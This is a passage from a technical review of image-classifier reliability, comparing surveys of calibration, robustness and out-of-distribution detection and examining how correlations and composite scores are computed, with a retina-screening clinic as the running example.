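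Wenzel and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's accuracy on one shifted dataset was its accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task. This seems to conflict with DomainBed, where selecting models by their accuracy on a left-out domain worked less well than selecting them on images from the training domains. But about two of the 3.4 points that ordinary training lost under the left-out-domain method came from Colored MNIST. That method also leaves the candidate models with fewer domains to train on, while Wenzel and colleagues tested finished models on data that wasn't needed for training. A clinic that can get a few hundred graded photographs from a second hospital should probably keep them out of training and use them to compare its candidate classifiers before relying on a ranking from a public benchmark.

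## Across many models, do reliability measures rise together?

A clinic comparing classifiers will usually measure their accuracy and perhaps calibration. It is less likely to test them against attackers, unknown diseases and many kinds of corruption, so it would help to know whether a classifier that does well on one measure tends to do well on the others. Mucsányi and colleagues found mostly medium correlations between uncertainty tasks on ImageNet, but all their methods started from the same pretrained network. Surveys of more varied models seem to contradict each other.

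### What the surveys found

Corso and colleagues evaluated 521 image classifiers, including 287 they trained themselves. The images came from three WILDS datasets of wildlife photographs (iWildCam), satellite images (FMoW) and tissue samples (Camelyon17). WILDS is a collection of real tasks with natural shifts. For each dataset, the researchers calculated $R^2$ between every pair of their five reliability measures. Most values were below 0.2, so one measure usually accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another.

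The main exception was a positive correlation between calibration and robustness to distribution shift on all three datasets. In-distribution accuracy and adversarial robustness also had a weak negative correlation. Other relationships appeared on only one dataset. For example, OOD detection was related to several measures on satellite images, and accuracy was related to calibration on tissue samples. Corso and colleagues concluded that the measures are largely independent.

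Hesse and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 326 published ImageNet models. Five of their nine measures are accuracy, calibration error, and robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to images from other domains, such as sketches. The sixth is class balance, which is high when accuracy and confidence vary little from class to class. Object focus is high when replacing an image's background with one from another class reduces accuracy only a little. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. The last measure is the number of parameters.

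Most of these measures improved together. More accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks and to other domains, and their accuracy was more even across classes. Object focus correlated strongly with every other measure except calibration error, which did not correlate significantly with most of the others.

Tran and colleagues asked whether one can predict a model's reliability before fine-tuning it. They correlated each model's loss on held-out pretraining data with its results on each task, averaged over datasets. For most tasks, the correlation was strong. It was strongest for open set AUROC, at 0.99. For few-shot accuracy, it was stronger with 25 labelled examples per class than with one.

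The two exceptions were expected calibration error and the AUROC for error detection, which the paper calls "calibration AUROC". So the result doesn't support using pretraining loss to predict how well a model's confidence will separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

The 0.99 correlation is also based on few models. Tran and colleagues list fourteen vision models in their open set comparison, and the correlation probably uses a similar number. Twelve seem to be variants of one large network. Five of those differ only in their fine-tuning, so they should all have the same pretraining loss.

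The fourteen models' results are also unevenly spread. Averaged over five open set tests, the twelve large variants have AUROCs between 93.0% and 94.2%, the medium-sized network has 92.0%, and the small one has 89.3%. The small network alone accounts for about three quarters of the variance in these averages. If the correlation was computed from these models, it mostly shows that a small network has a higher loss and a lower AUROC than large ones.

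### Pooled and centred correlations

The two large surveys also calculated their correlations differently. Corso and colleagues sorted their models into seven families: ordinary training, data augmentation, adversarial training, ensembles, fine-tuned pretrained networks, special loss functions, and training with extra unlabelled data. Before calculating the correlations, they centred the scores by subtracting the family's average from each model's score, to remove correlations that come from the techniques themselves. Hesse and colleagues pooled all 326 models without centring.

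This choice alone can turn a near-perfect correlation into none. Suppose there are two families of four classifiers, and each pair of numbers gives a classifier's accuracy and its AUROC for unknown classes, both in percent:

- Family A: (50, 62), (50, 58), (54, 62), (54, 58)
- Family B: (70, 82), (70, 78), (74, 82), (74, 78)

Within each family, the more accurate classifiers are no better at detecting unknown classes. But family B averages 20 points more than family A on both measures. The covariance of all eight classifiers is the sum of a part from within families and a part from between them:

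$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(x,y\mid \mathrm{family})\bigr]}_{\text{within families}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x\mid \mathrm{family}],\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid \mathrm{family}]\bigr)}_{\text{between families}}$$

Here the covariance of the two measures is 0 within families and 100 between families. Each measure has a variance of 104, of which 4 comes from within families and 100 from between them. The pooled correlation is therefore 100/104, or about 0.96. Once each family is centred on its own mean, both consist of the points (−2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, 2) and (2, −2), and the correlation is 0.

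Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. B is the better choice between the families because it is better on both measures. Among the classifiers within B, however, accuracy does not predict AUROC.

Centring also removes the evidence that matters most for transfer. Suppose the families in the example differ only in one technique, which family B uses and family A doesn't. The technique has then raised both measures by 20 points, so its gain has transferred completely, yet the centred correlation is still 0. Corso and colleagues defined most of their families by technique, so their low $R^2$ values show that, among models built with similar techniques, choosing the best model on one measure is a poor way to find the best on another. These values don't show that a technique's gains fail to transfer.

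A high pooled correlation doesn't establish transfer either, since family B might also have had more training data.

### When pooling hides a relationship

Pooling different architectures can also hide a relationship. Across all their models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness (p = 0.84), but the correlation was negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. The pooled result would mislead a developer who works with only one of these architectures.

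The result also depends on which models are in the collection. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial and corruption robustness rise together. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this on a smaller set of models like the ones in that study, with a correlation of 0.65. On the same set, adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.69 with robustness to other domains. Both correlations disappeared in the full collection.

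One group of networks may explain part of the difference, because it pulls the pooled correlation down. Hesse and colleagues included 19 networks for each of three recent training recipes, up to 57 of the 326 models. Under attack, these networks kept between 32% and 47% of their ordinary accuracy on average, compared with 12% for the same architectures with standard training. On corrupted images, they kept only 4% to 6%, compared with 50% for the standard networks.

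Hesse and colleagues suggest that these networks overfit the training distribution. The corruption scores are so low that a mismatch in image processing could also explain them. Either way, a survey with fewer of these networks could have found a different correlation.

### How much centring explains

Nobody seems to have calculated both kinds of correlation on the same collection of models, so it is uncertain how much of the disagreement comes from centring. Hesse and colleagues repeated their analysis within subgroups and found that the correlations among convolutional networks and among transformers were similar overall to those for all models. Among transformers, the significant correlations also changed little when they separated models trained on ImageNet from those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. The difference between older convolutional networks and newer transformers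 therefore does not fully explain why the measures move together.

But these subgroups are broad. A group such as "transformers trained on ImageNet" still includes small and large networks trained with several strategies, which narrower families would separate.

Corso and colleagues' fine-tuned models are a similarly mixed family, with several architectures, three sizes of one transformer and four kinds of pretraining. More pairs of measures were positively correlated within this family than in the full analysis, and the link between robustness and calibration was stronger. We would expect this if measures rise together mainly when a group contains models of very different quality. Bad training settings could have the same effect, since Corso and colleagues drew the settings at random and a bad one may lower several scores at once.

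Hesse and colleagues have published the scores of all their models, so other researchers could group the models by family, centre the scores within each family and see which correlations remain.

### Other differences between the surveys

Some of the disagreement comes only from how the researchers describe their results. An $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. With 326 independent models, any correlation stronger than about 0.11 is statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.3 would be significant in the survey of Hesse and colleagues, while Corso and colleagues would report it as an $R^2$ of 0.09 and see no strong relationship. But many of the 326 models share an architecture or training set, so they are not independent, and the threshold for significance should be higher than 0.11.

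Measurement error may have lowered the correlations on WILDS. Corso and colleagues used 1,024 images to measure in-distribution accuracy but attacked only 128 to measure adversarial robustness. If a model classifies 30% of attacked images correctly, a random sample of 128 gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The error in comparing two models would be smaller if both were tested on the same images, but it could still hide a modest relationship.

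The two studies also drew their models from different sources. Hesse and colleagues used public models, which developers presumably released because they worked well. Corso and colleagues trained their own models and kept all of them, including those with unfavourable settings, but they warn that their correlations may apply only to the range of scores their models achieved.

Both surveys divide accuracy under shift by ordinary accuracy, which doesn't fully separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose every model lies on the same line, which predicts 50% shifted accuracy for a model with 75% ordinary accuracy and 65% for one with 85%. The ratios are 0.67 and 0.76, so the more accurate model looks more robust, although neither has any effective robustness. Some of the correlation that Hesse and colleagues found between accuracy and robustness to other domains could therefore come from this line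 rather than from effective robustness.

The surveys are hardest to compare on detecting unfamiliar inputs, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Hesse and colleagues left it out, so their results can't be used to check the strongest correlation reported by Tran and colleagues. Corso and colleagues included it, but their unfamiliar images differed much more from the training data than those of Tran and colleagues, which were mostly photographs of new classes. In Corso and colleagues' survey, for instance, a wildlife classifier had to flag satellite photographs, tissue samples, microscope images of cells and random noise. Corso and colleagues also averaged the AUROC of four detectors (maximum softmax, maximum logit, the energy score and ODIN), while Tran and colleagues used only maximum softmax.

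These choices would tend to weaken the link with accuracy on WILDS. Vaze and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy is a weaker predictor of how well a model detects unknown classes when those classes are very different from the known ones. Averaging four detectors also mixes scores that can rank models differently, and Corso and colleagues found substantial variation between the detectors.

### Why measures can vary independently

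Corso and colleagues attribute the low correlations they found to underspecification, a term they take from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training problem is underspecified if many different models solve it equally well. Models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data can then behave very differently in other conditions.

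A simple classifier shows how this happens. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two features of a retina photograph that always have the same value in the training data, and let the classifier compute the logit

$$z = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

where a positive logit means "disease". In the training data, $z$ equals $x_1$ whatever the value of $w$. Neither the training data nor an ordinary test set can favour one value over another, so $w$ may depend on the random numbers that started the training.

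If a new camera removes the second feature, so that $x_2 = 0$, the logit becomes $w\,x_1$. Classifiers with $w = 1$ and $w = 0.25$ still give the same answers, but for a photograph with $x_1 = 4$, the first has a confidence of 0.98 and the second 0.73. If the camera instead reverses the sign of the second feature, the logit becomes $(2w-1)\,x_1$, and every classifier with $w$ below one half gets every answer wrong. Ordinary accuracy would not have predicted the change in calibration or the drop in accuracy.

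Underspecification could explain the low correlations within families, but so could measurement error or a narrow range of scores. A more direct test would compare networks that differ only in their random seed, and the WILDS models include 3 to 10 such repeats for each algorithm. If the repeats have nearly equal accuracy but differ widely on other measures, by more than measurement error can explain, underspecification is the likely cause.

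### General model quality

The measures could still rise together between families if some models are simply better than others. Suppose each model has a general quality $q$, and two of its scores are

$$x = q + e_x, \qquad y = q + e_y$$

where $e_x$ and $e_y$ are independent influences that each affect only one score. If both have the same variance, the correlation between the scores is

$$\mathrm{corr}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

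With $\mathrm{Var}(e) = 4$ and $\mathrm{Var}(q) = 100$, this gives 0.96, as in the pooled example. Among models of equal quality, $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is zero, so the correlation is also zero. In a moderately varied family with $\mathrm{Var}(q) = 4$, it is 0.5. The correlation between the same measures therefore depends on how much the models in a collection vary in quality.

On this account, underspecification is compatible with general quality, because training leaves the individual influences $e_x$ and $e_y$ undetermined, while differences in data, network size or pretraining change $q$.

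Tran and colleagues provide some evidence about what $q$ might be. Training loss on their large pretraining collection of web images correlated at −0.98 with their overall reliability score, so models that fitted the collection better were more reliable. The correlation was −0.97 for robust generalisation, −0.98 for adaptation and −0.76 for uncertainty. They conclude that a network's capacity to fit its data, and training that uses this capacity, are among the most important ingredients of reliability. These figures, like the 0.99 for open set recognition, may depend heavily on the small networks.

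Loss on the final task was less informative than pretraining loss. Training loss on ImageNet had a correlation of −0.96 with the robustness score but only 0.04 with the uncertainty score. Its correlation with the adaptation score was 0.44, so models with a lower loss tended to adapt slightly worse.

A model's general quality may also carry over to only some kinds of image. On the standard test set for diabetic retinopathy, Tran and colleagues' largest vision model, pretrained on web images, reached 90.0% accuracy, while the best single ResNet-50 from earlier work, trained from scratch, reached 90.9%. Tran and colleagues suggest that retina scans look too different from the pretraining images. A model with a low pretraining loss on web photographs may therefore not be the best one for a clinic's patients.

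Raising one score will not necessarily raise the others, even if general quality affects them all, because a technique can change $e_x$ without changing $q$. Temperature scaling, for example, improves calibration without changing accuracy.

### Calibration

Calibration error was an exception to the common pattern for both Hesse and colleagues and Tran and colleagues, but on WILDS calibration was in the only pair of measures with a consistent positive correlation. This is probably partly because Corso and colleagues calculate their calibration score by averaging the ECE over the ordinary test set and three shifted ones, and use the same three shifted sets to measure robustness.

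A model's accuracy on shifted data can affect its calibration there. Suppose two models are 90% accurate on ordinary images, with an average confidence of 0.90. Under shift, the first falls to 80% accuracy and the second to 60%, while both remain 0.88 confident on average. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is then 0.08 for the first model and 0.28 for the second, and expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than this gap. Unless confidence falls along with accuracy, a less robust model will also be less well calibrated on shifted data.

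Hesse and colleagues instead measure calibration on ordinary ImageNet images, where this link is absent. Their findings on accuracy and calibration are inconsistent. In one place they list only robustness to other domains, class balance and shape bias as significantly correlated with calibration error, but elsewhere they report a significant negative correlation between calibration error and accuracy. Calibration error tended to rise with accuracy among convolutional networks and fall with it among transformers, but neither correlation was significant. On this evidence, it would be unwise to infer a model's calibration from its accuracy, especially since measuring calibration takes only a labelled test set.

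### Combining measures in one score

All three groups also combine their measures into a single score for ranking models. Corso and colleagues convert each measure to a scale on which higher is better. If $p_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is in-distribution accuracy, $p_i$ is accuracy on shifted dataset $i$ and $p_{\mathrm{ADV}}$ is accuracy under attack, the five scores are

$$s_{\mathrm{ID}} = p_{\mathrm{ID}}, \quad s_{\mathrm{DS}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{p_i}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}}, \quad s_{\mathrm{ADV}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ADV}}}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}}, \quad s_{\mathrm{CAL}} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{ECE}}}{0.5}, \quad s_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \overline{\mathrm{AUROC}}$$

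where the bars denote averages over test sets and over detectors. The holistic reliability score is their weighted average:

$$s_{\mathrm{HR}} = \sum_{k} w_k s_k$$

Corso and colleagues give each measure a weight of 0.2 but say the application should determine the weights. The table compares two imaginary retina classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
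| Robustness to shift | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| OOD detection | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **0.70** | **0.74** |
| **Score without adversarial robustness** | **0.85** | **0.775** |

With equal weights, B ranks first. But if the clinic's own staff take all the photographs, there may be no opportunity to attack the classifier. Setting the adversarial weight to zero and the others to 0.25 puts A first. Adversarial robustness also strongly affected the real scores. Fine-tuned models gained less on Camelyon17 than on the other datasets, mainly because they were easy to attack.

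Even with equal weights, the scales determine how much each improvement counts. Because ECE is divided by 0.5, reducing it by 0.05 adds as much to the score as raising accuracy by ten percentage points. On Camelyon17, where every model was more than 70% accurate, Corso and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 70% became 0 and 100% became 1. An improvement from 94% to 97% there raises the accuracy score from 0.8 to 0.9.

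Because both robustness scores are ratios to ordinary accuracy, a fall in ordinary accuracy can raise the overall score. A classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy, 72% accuracy on every shifted dataset and 36% under attack scores 0.80 for shift and 0.40 for attack. If its ordinary accuracy falls to 80% and nothing else changes, its accuracy score drops by 0.10, but its shift and attack scores rise to 0.90 and 0.45, so the overall score rises by 0.01.

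Tran and colleagues average many more results. If $\tilde{m}_j$ is the normalised value of metric $j$, their score for vision models is

$$S = \frac{1}{139}\sum_{j=1}^{139}\tilde{m}_j$$

Averaging all metrics equally gives more weight to tasks with more metrics. Few-shot learning uses nine datasets, each with four different numbers of examples, which makes 36 possible results, while label uncertainty uses two datasets. If each of these results counts as one metric, few-shot learning makes up about 26% of the score and label uncertainty about 1.4%. A model could then get a high score despite poor results on a task with few metrics.

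The QUBA score of Hesse and colleagues deals with differences in scale by comparing each model with the rest of their collection:

$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's result on measure $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure over the collection, excluding the top and bottom tenth of models. The signs of calibration error and the number of parameters are reversed, because lower is better. A score of 1 means that the model is, on average across the measures, one standard deviation better than the mean.

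The three kinds of robustness each have a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias each have 1/2, and the other four measures each have 1. The number of parameters therefore counts as much as all three kinds of robustness together. This is reasonable for a phone with little memory, but a hospital with a large server might prefer to leave size out. The holistic reliability score doesn't include size.

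Hesse and colleagues tested whether the QUBA ranking depends on which models are in the collection. They recalculated the means and standard deviations five times, each time from 100 randomly chosen models, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.97. Doubling the weight of accuracy, robustness, calibration, or the object focus and shape bias measures left the top five fairly stable, but extra weight on class balance brought one family of models to the top.

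This stability partly reflects the correlations between the measures. In the earlier example, every classifier in family B beats every classifier in family A on both measures, so B wins with any weights. Within family B, the classifiers (74, 78) and (70, 82) tie at 76 with equal weights, but (74, 78) wins if the first measure has a weight of 0.6, and (70, 82) wins if the second does. Weights matter most in choices among similar models, which developers often have to make.

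Changing how a property is measured can matter more than changing its weight. Hesse and colleagues normally test adversarial robustness with two fairly simple attacks. When they used AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks, nearly every model without adversarial training failed. The mean share of accuracy that models kept fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03. An adversarially trained network that kept 0.72 was now about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Adversarial robustness is one eighteenth of the total weight, but it contributed roughly 1.3 of this network's QUBA score of 1.45. Adversarially trained models took the top five places, and none of them had been in the top five before.

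Corso and colleagues acknowledge that a single number hides detail, and they set no minimum values because the acceptable level of failure depends on the use. They note that aviation can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while much higher rates are acceptable in some medical settings where the alternative is also risky. In any weighted average, a good result on one measure can offset a dangerous result on another. A clinic that needs its classifier to flag unknown diseases should set a minimum score for flagging them and reject any model below it before comparing overall scores.

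## Which techniques improve several measures, and can specialised ones be combined?

If no available classifier meets the clinic's minimum for flagging unknown diseases, someone has to build a better one, preferably without making it worse at anything else. Three of the groups that surveyed whole models also studied the effects of particular techniques. Hesse and colleagues pair models that use a technique with models of the same or a similar architecture that don't, and compare the averages. Tran and colleagues add parts to one kind of network. Corso and colleagues often compare the best model trained with a technique against their best baseline, which had ordinary training.

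Comparing only the best model from each group favours techniques that the researchers tried many times. Suppose a technique does nothing, and overall scores vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the best of 5 models will score about 0.035 above the mean, and the best of 50 about 0.067 above it. If the baseline group has 5 models and the other has 50, the useless technique will seem to add about 0.03. Corso and colleagues report improvements of mostly 0.08 to 0.12 on their holistic reliability score, the equally weighted average of five measures, so this effect could explain part of the improvements but probably not all.

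### Large-scale pretraining

Corso and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained in four ways. The first used labelled ImageNet pictures, and the second used Instagram pictures with their hashtags as labels. The third, CLIP, trains a network to match pictures with captions, and the fourth, masked autoencoding, trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture. On wildlife photographs, all four substantially improved calibration, OOD detection and robustness to distribution shift, and raised the overall score by more than 0.1. Masked autoencoding most reliably gave the highest robustness to shift, but even ordinary ImageNet pretraining brought large benefits.

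Architecture mattered too. Among five architectures with the same ImageNet pretraining, only the vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were clearly more robust to shift on the satellite images and tissue samples. On the wildlife photographs, larger transformers were slightly better on almost every measure. Across the three datasets, the largest transformer was also less sensitive to its training settings, which helps anyone who can't run a long search for good ones.

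The matched comparisons by Hesse and colleagues show more clearly which measures improve. Each cell in the table below gives the average without the change, then with it. The three robustness columns give the share of ordinary accuracy that models keep. Calibration error is the geometric mean of ECE and a variant computed class by class. The errors in this variant are tiny because most of the 1,000 classes receive almost no probability for a given image, so the combined figures are much smaller than an ordinary ECE.

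| Change | Accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Other domains | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger labelled dataset, convolutional networks | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
| Larger labelled dataset, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, whole network fine-tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
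| Self-supervised pretraining, only the final layer trained | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Vision-language training | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Moving from ImageNet to the larger ImageNet-21k cut calibration error by more than 40% and improved accuracy for both types of network. Only transformers became more robust to other domains, such as sketches, but they also became easier to attack.

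Self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, had different effects depending on how the network was adapted afterwards. Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet improved most measures but tended to increase calibration error. Training only the final layer improved calibration but made most measures worse. Self-supervised models also tend to learn from larger datasets, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of data.

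The gain under attack is also doubtful. Under AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks, fully fine-tuned self-supervised models kept 7% of their accuracy, the same as their ordinary counterparts.

Vision-language models such as CLIP have the most uneven results. They classify an image by finding the class name that fits it best, without training on ImageNet's labels. They keep all their accuracy on other domains, while their counterparts are slightly more accurate on ImageNet but keep only 56% of that accuracy. However, the vision-language models' calibration error is nearly eight times as high. Their training data probably includes many sketches and drawings, but Hesse and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain their accuracy on other domains, because they took 14 of the 15 highest places on that measure, ahead of other models with similarly large training sets.

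Fine-tuning such a model on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but can remove some of its robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, found a simple remedy, which is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$$

Corso and colleagues cite their results in a survey of methods. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 68.6% on five shifted test sets. Averaging two networks into one gave 87.1% and 77.4%, and the averaged network takes no more compute to run than either original. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show how averaging affects the network's confidence.

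### Ensembles

Corso and colleagues built ensembles of up to five models by taking a weighted sum of their logits, with the weights chosen for accuracy on in-distribution validation images. Ensembling improved every measure except OOD detection, which barely changed. It raised the overall score by an average of 0.12 over the three datasets, the largest average gain of any technique they tested. Five models were hardly better than four.

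Each ensemble in their results was the most accurate of 50 random combinations on validation images, so some of the gain comes from selection. For OOD detection, they applied only the same four detectors to the combined logits and did not test a score based on how much the members disagree. In the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, ensembles detected corrupted photographs well, at least once the corruption was fairly strong, so the lack of improvement on WILDS may not hold elsewhere.

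An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes, because averaging two networks that are wrong about the same photographs changes little. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) studied models trained in very different ways. In one example from that work, reported in Corso and colleagues' survey, a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet gained 7% when combined with a slightly less accurate model (75.5%) trained on images and text.

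Running several networks takes a lot of computation, which could instead be used to run one larger network. Tran and colleagues compared the two options using vision transformers in three sizes: small (22 million parameters), base (87 million) and large (325 million). Each step up in size takes about as much computation as running four copies of the smaller network. The larger single network tended to do better than an ensemble of four smaller ones on both ImageNet accuracy and the overall reliability score.

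Ovadia and colleagues had found that ensembling helped a network under moderate or strong corruption, but doubling its number of filters did not. The results may differ because Tran and colleagues pretrained their networks on a huge collection of images, which gives a larger network more to learn. A team that trains from scratch on a few thousand retina photographs may be closer to the situation of Ovadia and colleagues.

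### Data augmentation

Corso and colleagues tested AugMix and RandAugment, which applies a random sequence of image operations to each training picture. The best models trained with these methods scored about 0.08 higher overall on average, with the largest improvement in calibration. The paper's results section reports improvement on all the measures, but its discussion excludes in-distribution accuracy. Techniques that make a network less sensitive to changes in the image also improved its calibration, which fits AugMix's better calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

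These figures are for the best augmented models. Some of the others had poor settings, so a developer who trains only one model might see a smaller gain.

Most augmentation methods were first designed to improve one measure. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2022) aims to improve several at once. It mixes each training picture with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are abstract images that strongly activate particular units of a trained network. It starts with the picture or an altered copy of it, then repeats a mixing step a random number of times. Each step combines the current result with a fractal, a feature visualisation or another altered copy of the picture, by addition or multiplication with random weights. The label stays the same. Hendrycks and colleagues chose fractals because they contain intricate structure that simple operations such as cropping and rotation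 can't supply.

PixMix improved on ordinary training in all five areas tested: performance on corrupted images, steadiness of predictions as an image gradually changes, performance under attack, calibration, and detection of unfamiliar images. Other augmentation methods had mixed effects. Mixup, for instance, improved calibration but made the network worse at detecting unfamiliar images. It similarly lowered AUROC on the OOD datasets used by Wang and colleagues.

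The comparison is good evidence that one technique can help with several tasks, because the same training method produced all the improvements. It is weaker evidence that gains transfer without tuning, since the researchers designed PixMix with all five measures in mind. The improvement on attacked images was also small, and the networks still got most of them wrong.

### Adversarial training

In the survey by Corso and colleagues, only adversarial training consistently produced high adversarial robustness. It also slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. On wildlife photographs, some adversarially trained models were worse calibrated and less robust to distribution shift, but these effects did not appear consistently on the other datasets.

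Hesse and colleagues compared eleven adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary counterparts. The share of accuracy kept under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while accuracy without an attack fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The difference was larger under AutoAttack, 0.04 against 0.68, so the gain does not depend on a weak test. Shape bias rose from 0.29 to 0.72, but accuracy became less even across classes.

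Their conclusion that adversarial training improves robustness to other domains is less secure. The share of ordinary accuracy that models kept on other domains rose only from 0.60 to 0.63, and the difference was not statistically significant. If we multiply each share by ordinary accuracy, the ordinary models get roughly 49% of images from other domains right and the adversarially trained ones roughly 47%. On corrupted images, the same calculation gives 54% for the ordinary models and 46% for the adversarially trained ones. A user who wants the most correct answers would therefore do better with the ordinary models on both kinds of image.

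The strength of the attacks used in training makes a large difference. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) evaluated 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them. Attack size is the largest total change to the pixels allowed in training, measured as a Euclidean distance. The last column gives accuracy under a separate, fairly weak attack.

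| Attack size in training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.81 | 40.90 | 35.76 | 18.88 |
| 0.25 | 74.14 | 42.02 | 38.23 | 61.23 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 30.65 | 33.09 | 53.63 |

Mild adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points, but it more than tripled accuracy under attack and slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images and on ImageNet-R's paintings and other renditions. Training against very large changes lowered accuracy in every column except the last, where it still did worse than mild training. Averaging over models trained against attacks of different sizes, as Hesse and colleagues do, can hide this difference. A developer who expects only small attacks may lose less accuracy than the eight points in their comparison.

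The effect of adversarial training on calibration depends on the models tested. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues found an improvement in *Robust Models Are Less Over-Confident* (2022). Hesse and colleagues reproduced this on three ResNets like those in that study, where the average ECE fell from 0.272 to 0.088. Across their eleven more varied pairs, however, the combined calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement may therefore be specific to older convolutional networks, which already tend to be overconfident.

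### Longer training and a doubtful collapse

*ResNet Strikes Back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) introduced three training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which combine stronger augmentation, newer optimisers and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They differ mainly in training length, at 600, 300 and 100 epochs. In Hesse and colleagues' survey, networks trained with these recipes seemed hard to attack but had strange corruption scores, keeping only 4% to 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images.

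Gavrikov and Keuper's results make this very doubtful. It would mean that popular training recipes make a network nearly useless on a noisy or blurred photograph, but their ResNet-50 trained with A3 scored 41.03% on ImageNet-C, close to the ordinary ResNet-50's 41.12%.

The two studies may not have used the same set of corruptions, since Gavrikov and Keuper average over 19, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for tuning, but this can't explain the difference. Even if the A3 ResNet-50 had classified every image with those four corruptions correctly, it would still have averaged 25% on the other 15. The ResNet-50 is also unlikely to be an exception. Its accuracy is about 78% on clean images, and it keeps about half of that under corruption. If one of Hesse and colleagues' 19 A3 networks kept that much, the other 18 would have to keep less than 2% on average for the mean to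 be 4%.

A mistake in image processing is a more plausible cause. The pictures in ImageNet-C are already resized and cropped, and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that some earlier studies resize and crop them again, which removes detail. That mistake would probably affect ordinary networks too, so if processing is to blame, something specific to these networks must have gone wrong. Their check covers only one architecture and one recipe. But until somebody reruns the tests, the reported collapse is not a good reason to avoid these recipes, and correlations that depend heavily on these networks remain in doubt.

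The recipes' apparent benefits are also uncertain. Under the simpler attacks, A1 networks kept 47% of their accuracy and ordinary networks kept 12%. Under AutoAttack, they kept 5% and 3%. The simpler attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a damaging change, and can miss one when the gradient points in an unhelpful direction. AutoAttack also includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. A1's large gain under the simpler attacks is probably due more to those attacks failing than to real resistance.

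The effect of A1 and A2 on calibration depended on the architecture. Across all 19 architectures, they lowered the combined calibration error. But on five ResNets, they raised the average ECE from 0.040 with ordinary training to 0.085 with A1 and 0.103 with A2.

### Group labels and unlabelled images

Group-aware methods, which use labels such as which camera took a photograph, had weaker effects on WILDS. They include CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. Corso and colleagues found that these methods did not consistently improve robustness to distribution shift, although researchers developed them for the kind of natural shift found in WILDS. The methods slightly improved calibration on wildlife photographs and had little effect on the other datasets.

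Methods that train on extra unlabelled images from the same task did somewhat better, but which measure improved most depended on the dataset. On satellite images it was robustness to shift, while on tissue samples the larger gains were in calibration and OOD detection. The best algorithm for each measure also differed between datasets, so none is an obvious choice for a new dataset. Corso and colleagues note that a better search for settings might change these results.

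### How Plex combines its parts

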